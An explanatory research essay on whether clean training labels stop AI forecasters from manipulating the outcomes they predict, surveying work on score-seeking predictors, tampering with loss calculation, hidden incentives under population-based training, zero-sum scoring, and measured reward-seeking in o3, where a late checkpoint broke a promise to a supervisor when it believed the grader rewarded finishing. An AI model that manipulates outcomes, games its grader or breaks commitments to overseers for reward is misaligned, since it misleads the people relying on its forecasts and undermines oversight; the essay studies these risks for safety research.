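A predictor can learn from clean labels how likely a bank run is when nobody reads its forecast, but clean labels don't determine what it will forecast. If it has learned that this risk is 0.3, and has also learned how depositors react to the newspaper, it could still output 1.0 because a printed forecast of 1.0 has the lowest expected error. Whether it would do so depends on what its training rewarded and how it behaves in situations the training didn't cover.

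### What training rewards

Most predictors learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in whatever direction would have reduced the error on the training cases. Suppose the draw withholds a forecast p, and y records whether the bank then had a run. The slope of the squared error is 2(p − y). If the chance of a run is 0.3, the slope averages 2(p − 0.3), so the steps move the forecast toward 0.3 on average. The slope has no term for the effect of p on y, because a withheld forecast has no effect. The main argument that clean labels work is that if no influenced outcome reaches the loss, gradient descent never rewards influence, such as a knack for frightening depositors.

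Simple gradient descent doesn't reward influence even when the labels are influenced. Oesterheld and colleagues analyze a predictor that learns from published forecasts but treats the outcome's distribution as fixed during each update, which is the stop-gradient operation described earlier. For a yes-or-no event, the slope of its expected score is

G″(p) × (g(p) − p)

where g(p) is the probability of the event after p is published, and G″(p) is a positive number that depends on the scoring rule. It is 2 for squared error and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic score. Whatever the rule, the slope is zero only at a self-consistent forecast, where g(p) = p. The earlier result for squared error, which stopped at 0.6 in the running example instead of climbing to 1.0, is one case of this.

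Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that repeated small training steps converge to a self-consistent forecast if they start close to it and the published forecast affects the outcome weakly enough. If a newspaper trained a predictor this way on all its printed forecasts, the predictor would be biased, but it would not exaggerate to make events more predictable.

Labels influenced by the forecasts are a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, which tries out different forecasts and makes the better-scoring ones more common, whatever the reason for their scores. If the newspaper prints 0.5 for some banks and 0.7 for others, the expected squared errors are 0.25 and 0.23, so training favors 0.7, and later rounds would favor something higher. If the forecasts stay sealed, the errors are 0.25 and 0.37, so training favors 0.5. *FutureWorld* and several other language-model forecasters learn from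 rewards, so clean labels would remove a real incentive to influence outcomes if people acted on their forecasts.

The push toward 1.0 also depends on the training method. Some methods sample many forecasts for the same question and score them all against one outcome. If the newspaper printed only one of them, the forecasts closest to what happened would score best, and most of the push would disappear.

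### Predictors that clean data can't tell apart

The argument so far concerns what training rewards, but several kinds of predictor can earn the same reward. Here are three, all of which understand how depositors react:

- An estimator reports the risk of a run as if nobody will read the forecast.
- A score-seeker gives whatever answer will get the best score in training.
- An accuracy-seeker wants each forecast to end up close to the outcome, whether or not anyone scores it.

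The table shows their answers for the bank in the running example.

| Predictor | Question about a past event | Holdout that withholds 10 percent, with the draw hidden | Every forecast printed and scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score-seeker | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy-seeker | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

All three give the same answer on past events and get the same loss, so a million more such questions would not favor one over another. This is an underdetermination argument, because the data are compatible with several predictors that would behave differently after deployment, and the data alone can't determine which one training produces.

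A holdout does better than a fixed dataset because it tests the predictor under the conditions of actual use. The accuracy-seeker can't tell which forecasts the draw will withhold, so it chooses 0.75, the answer with the lowest average error across withheld and printed cases. On the withheld cases, that answer has an expected squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.21 for an answer of 0.3, so training works against the accuracy-seeker.

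A holdout can't distinguish the score-seeker from the estimator, because reporting 0.3 is also the best way to get a good score. Their identical answers are reassuring while the holdout lasts. But if the operator later starts scoring printed forecasts, or a leak lets the predictor influence the withheld cases, the score-seeker has a reason to change its answer and the estimator doesn't.

In AI safety, inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective used in its training. Choosing an objective that captures what people want is a separate problem, usually called outer alignment. Inner alignment in this sense may not be enough for predictors, because the score-seeker pursues its training objective perfectly but its forecasts are trustworthy only while the scoring procedure is sound.

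### Tampering, episodes and later forecasts

Dai and several other researchers discussed versions of this problem in 2019, in the comments on Dai's post about counterfactual oracles. Turner objected that a capable predictor could tamper with the machine that calculates its loss. Another participant replied that gradient descent wouldn't train a predictor to tamper. Training would stop changing a predictor that gave itself zero loss, but it would also stop changing one that disrupted its training in any other way. On this view, Turner's worry was an inner alignment problem.

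Dai then compared a predictor that tries to minimize the true distance between its forecast and the label with one that tries to minimize the number the grading machine outputs. The two behave alike in every training episode without tampering. Dai first thought that finding a way to get the first kind would fully answer Turner's objection, but soon withdrew this because even that predictor can reduce the true distance by changing the label. The design needs a predictor that minimizes its loss while ignoring any influence it has on the label, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

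The commenters also discussed whether a predictor might sacrifice accuracy on one question to make later questions easier. One of them, Ofer, imagined a learning algorithm that keeps a model after a successful episode and randomizes all its parameters after a failure. Suppose one model succeeds in 70 percent of episodes, and another, which manipulates events to make later episodes easier, succeeds in 90 percent. The first lasts 3.3 episodes on average and the second lasts 10. If the randomization produces both equally often, the manipulative model will be in use three times as much, even though the algorithm checks only the current episode.

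Dai pointed out that gradient descent doesn't work like this. It follows the slope of the loss in the current episode, so it moves away from parameters that increase that loss in order to reduce a later one. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms, which copy successful models and discard the others. In November 2019, Ofer added a note that the argument about the imaginary algorithm didn't seem to apply to common practical ones.

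Christiano wouldn't have called Ofer's algorithm episodic, because it favors good performance across the whole run. He suggested asking whether an algorithm makes a given property more likely in the models it produces. Under Ofer's algorithm, any model that lasts a long time must do well in later episodes, so the algorithm clearly makes manipulation across episodes more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no obvious mechanism that does this, though Christiano noted that only a proof of convergence would rule one out. When Dai asked whether such proofs existed, he replied that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to optimizing the reward within each episode.

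Hubinger raised a different possibility, that models that optimize for later episodes might be simpler or easier for training to find, even if nothing rewards them for doing so. Dai at first took this to mean that gradient descent could get stuck on such a model, but on reflection thought that was unlikely. Some of the model's parameters would probably control how far ahead it optimizes, and training could keep adjusting them until the model optimized only for the current episode.

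Hubinger disagreed, arguing that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may learn to value later rewards within an episode. The episode's end is an artificial boundary, and since actions in one episode affect the next in the real world, the model may naturally generalize by looking past it. Dai answered that a counterfactual oracle trained by supervised learning needn't have multiple steps within an episode, so it might never learn to look ahead.

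A predictor that cares only about the current question might still help its successors if it reasons as though it were choosing for every copy that faces a similar question. In a related discussion, a participant argued that the oracle design seems to require a predictor that considers only what its own answer causes.

The exchange supports a narrow claim in favor of clean labels, that gradient descent on separate cases doesn't reward a predictor for manipulating one case to score better on another. It doesn't show which predictor training will produce when several score equally well.

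### Four routes to influence-seeking

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if no gradient runs through that influence.

The first is internal search. A model might generate several possible forecasts, estimate how each would score and choose the best one, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to do so. On clean data, this search returns 0.3. After deployment, it returns 1.0 if the model's score estimates include the effect of publishing the forecast. The more accurately the model predicts how depositors will react, the more precisely it can find the forecast that exploits their reactions.

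Selection can also happen outside gradient descent. Developers might copy the most successful of several models, as in the earlier choice between two checkpoints, but they can compare the models on clean cases. Customers might abandon forecasters whose published predictions have large errors, and clean labels can't stop them from preferring the forecaster whose predictions look most accurate.

The third route is generalization. A predictor trained entirely on historical data has never been able to influence an outcome. When it later learns that people read its forecasts, it must generalize to a new kind of situation, and its training is consistent with it being either the estimator or the accuracy-seeker. Bengio and colleagues respond with the safety bound described earlier, which assumes that dangerous predictors are rare and that training does not favor them.

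Hudson's final route is that people might develop powerful predictors by some process other than gradient-based updating. The argument from gradients would then not show what that process favors.

A predictor could also learn to seek influence by imitating people. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives. People sometimes exaggerate a warning to make others act, and a language model could learn to do the same from ordinary text before it is trained on any forecasting labels. A provenance rule for outcomes doesn't cover that earlier training.

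### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested the selection route with very small learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if exploiting it would improve performance but the learner behaves as though it weren't there. Their experiments check whether changing the learning algorithm can reveal the incentive without changing the loss.

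In the first experiment, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no variance on the next step and be perfectly predictable. Doing so adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error. A learner that used ordinary gradient descent almost never manipulated the numbers this way.

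Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the learners often made the manipulative prediction. Gradient descent still penalized each learner for that prediction, but a learner that had already reduced the next step's variance was more likely to be copied.

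The second experiment is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent to value only the current reward, so it should always defect. Again, population-based training often produced agents that cooperated with their future selves.

This happened even when selection took place after every round, so looking further ahead can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round and is benefiting from it. They tested this without a population, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards.

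| Previous action | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | −0.5 |
| Always the same as the current action | −0.5 | 0 |

Because the agent usually repeated its actions, cooperation could look as good as defection in its records. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. No one had set it up to value the future, and no outer process was selecting it.

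A forecaster could run into the same problem if its earlier printed forecasts affect later withheld cases. A version that often frightened depositors might face banks that had since become easier to predict, and in its records the improvement would look like a result of its current forecasts. This is another reason to prevent leaks between periods, since the correlation would not arise if no earlier forecast had influenced the cases.

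Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners among separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the first learner gains no advantage over its rivals. In both experiments, context swapping reduced manipulation to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was small populations with frequent selection, where agents in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

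The remedy failed in a third, slightly more realistic experiment, which simulated news recommendations. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The researchers trained populations of 20 recommenders and repeated the experiment 20 times. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. A single type of user usually dominated after a few hundred steps.

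More accurate recommenders may naturally have more effect on users, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at the same accuracy. Population-based training produced larger changes than ordinary training above 60 percent accuracy and smaller changes below it.

These experiments show that a safe learning rule isn't enough to prevent influence-seeking if a different process chooses among its results. They don't show that influence-seeking can arise from clean data, because none of the learners trained on clean labels and the environments were built to reward influence.

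### Training manipulation out of a predictor

Hudson studied the opposite problem, whether training can remove manipulation that a predictor has already learned. The experiments concern conditional forecasts, where a predictor can steer a decision maker by lying about one of the actions, as in the decision markets described earlier.

In one of the paper's examples, the better of two actions has a 50 percent chance of success and the other has a 25 percent chance. If the predictor reports both chances honestly, the decision maker chooses the better action, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it instead reports a 20 percent chance for the better action, the decision maker chooses the other one. The predictor's honest forecast for that action has a higher expected score, −0.56, because an outcome with a 25 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 50 percent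 chance.

Hudson proposes scoring at least two predictors against each other. Each gets its own score minus the average score of the others, so the results always sum to zero. A predictor gains nothing by steering the decision toward a more predictable action, because that raises every predictor's original score equally. The decision maker also considers only the most favorable forecast for each action. If one predictor misreports its forecast for the better action in the example and its rival reports honestly, the decision maker still chooses that action, and the first predictor loses about 0.22 points to the rival on average.

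The experiments used eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A small neural network generated the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker chose an action based on the predictors' forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the training gradient run through the forecasts' effect on that choice, which directly rewarded the models for manipulation.

Without any countermeasure, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker's results kept improving.

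In a second experiment, Hudson began with models that had already learned to manipulate and compared three ways of retraining them:

| Method | Effect on manipulation |
|---|---|
| Remove the gradient through the decision maker's choice | Declined |
| Score the model against an identical copy of itself | Declined at about the same rate |
| Score two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other | Declined faster and further |

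Removing the gradient stands in for training on historical data, where the predictor's answer couldn't have affected which action people took. Its success suggests that clean data can undo some learned manipulation. But identical zero-sum copies did just as well, and slightly different ones did better, perhaps because they led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. A predictor can keep making wrong predictions about an action for a long time if nobody takes that action and scores the result.

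In another of Hudson's checks, training a model on historical data before the main experiment made no major difference to the results. Starting with clean data didn't protect the model once later training rewarded manipulation.

These models were small networks that learned manipulation from an explicit gradient. They had probably not learned a general concept of scoring that they could apply to unfamiliar situations, so retraining them may be easier than retraining a model that reasons about its score. Hudson's theory also assumes that all predictors have access to the true probabilities. If one has much better information than its rival, it could again raise its score by steering the decision toward questions that only it can answer.

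### Whether trained models pursue their score

The score-seeker was hypothetical in 2019, but researchers have since tested whether large language models develop similar behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They faced the same underdetermination problem, because a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developer's intentions act alike when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

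The method changes a model's beliefs so that a reward-seeking model should act differently from one that isn't. It trains two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. For the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code. If each copy uses the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking on that task.

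The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or a company's leaders. It identified the right target on most tasks, though the model meant to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader grew during the run, while preferences between the other authorities changed little. On some individual tasks, the evidence for an increase was mixed.

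In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it could not finish its task without the tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. That kind of dependence would make a score-seeking forecaster dangerous if its scoring changed.

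vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers.

One explanation for reward-seeking is that it helps on almost every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes how training might favor a single goal that applies in every context, because training reinforces widely useful patterns of thought more often. For example, asking what the grader wants can help on any task, so it can be reinforced more often than a habit that helps only with spreadsheets. In a simple mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it is rare at first.

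This argument is weaker for a predictor trained only on clean forecasting questions. Estimating what will happen is also useful on every question, and on clean data it scores exactly as well as working out which forecast will score best. The argument applies better to language-model forecasters that developers build from a general model. If that model learned to seek reward on coding tasks, it could continue to do so when forecasting.

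Other research suggests how such a habit could persist or spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. In a small simulation where the reward depended only on an action's quality, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common if it was positively correlated with quality and less common if it was negatively correlated.

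Suppose a forecaster produces 10 percent of its answers by asking which forecast would score best, and the rest by estimating the risk. If both approaches score equally well on clean data, training doesn't favor either one. But the score-seeking answers might be slightly more accurate, perhaps because thinking about the score also catches careless errors. If each round of training then multiplies their odds by 1.2, they make up about 81 percent of answers after 20 rounds. This can happen even if the forecaster influenced none of the labels, as long as seeking a good score correlates with forecasting well.

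None of this shows that forecasters trained on clean labels seek influence. Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty tasks, where the grader's workings are often visible to the model. A forecaster graded against sealed outcomes may have less to exploit. Still, the team's results make it harder to assume that a well-behaved model has learned the intended objective just because it was rewarded for the right answers.

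### A test for forecasters

The contrastive method could be adapted to forecasts. Researchers would give two copies of a forecaster the same facts about a set of fictional banks. They would then train one copy on documents in which depositors ignore the newspaper and the other on documents in which depositors react as in the running example. Finally, they would tell each copy that the newspaper will print its answer and ask it for the probability of a run. A second set of banks, with an unread risk of 0.2, would make the results easier to interpret.

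| How the forecaster chooses its answer | Unread risk 0.3, depositors ignore forecasts | Unread risk 0.3, depositors react | Unread risk 0.2, depositors react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the unread risk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Looks for a forecast that will come true | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Minimizes its expected squared error | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |

Answers that jumped to opposite extremes for two kinds of bank would be evidence of influence-seeking if the banks' risks differed by only 10 percentage points when nobody read the answers. A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 would not be, since an honest forecaster might be trying to tell readers what will happen after they read its answer. Real forecasters would probably show a smaller shift. If answers to similar questions had a standard deviation of 15 points, 200 questions per copy could detect an average shift of 3 points at twice its standard error.

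To tell a score-seeker from an accuracy-seeker, the researchers could also vary what the documents say about scoring. If only sealed forecasts count toward the score and the forecaster can't tell which forecasts are sealed, a score-seeker should answer 0.3. If printed forecasts count too, it should exaggerate. An accuracy-seeker would exaggerate in both cases.

The documents would have to describe depositors and scoring rules without describing how forecasters respond, or the model might imitate what it had read. Højmark and colleagues took the same precaution. They also found that models can recognize a conflict stated in the prompt as a test and fit their answers to what the evaluators appear to want. This is a reason to teach the beliefs through training instead. The researchers would need to check that the forecaster had learned the beliefs, for example by asking what would happen to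 a bank after the newspaper printed 0.3. It should answer 0.45 if it believes that depositors react.

It would also help to run the test on a forecaster known to seek influence, such as one trained by reinforcement learning on printed forecasts in a simulated market. If the test failed to detect influence-seeking in that forecaster, a reassuring result from another model would be weak evidence. Comparing that forecaster with one trained on sealed cases from the same market would show how much clean labels help.

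Even a good test that changes a model's belief about scoring would miss some kinds of influence-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will earn a reward, from reward-hacking, where it earns a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A model can do either without the other. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments exploited their influence without any concept of a score, so the test would not expose them. To find such a predictor, the operator would have to check its behavior, starting with whether its forecasts are too extreme on cases where nobody read them.
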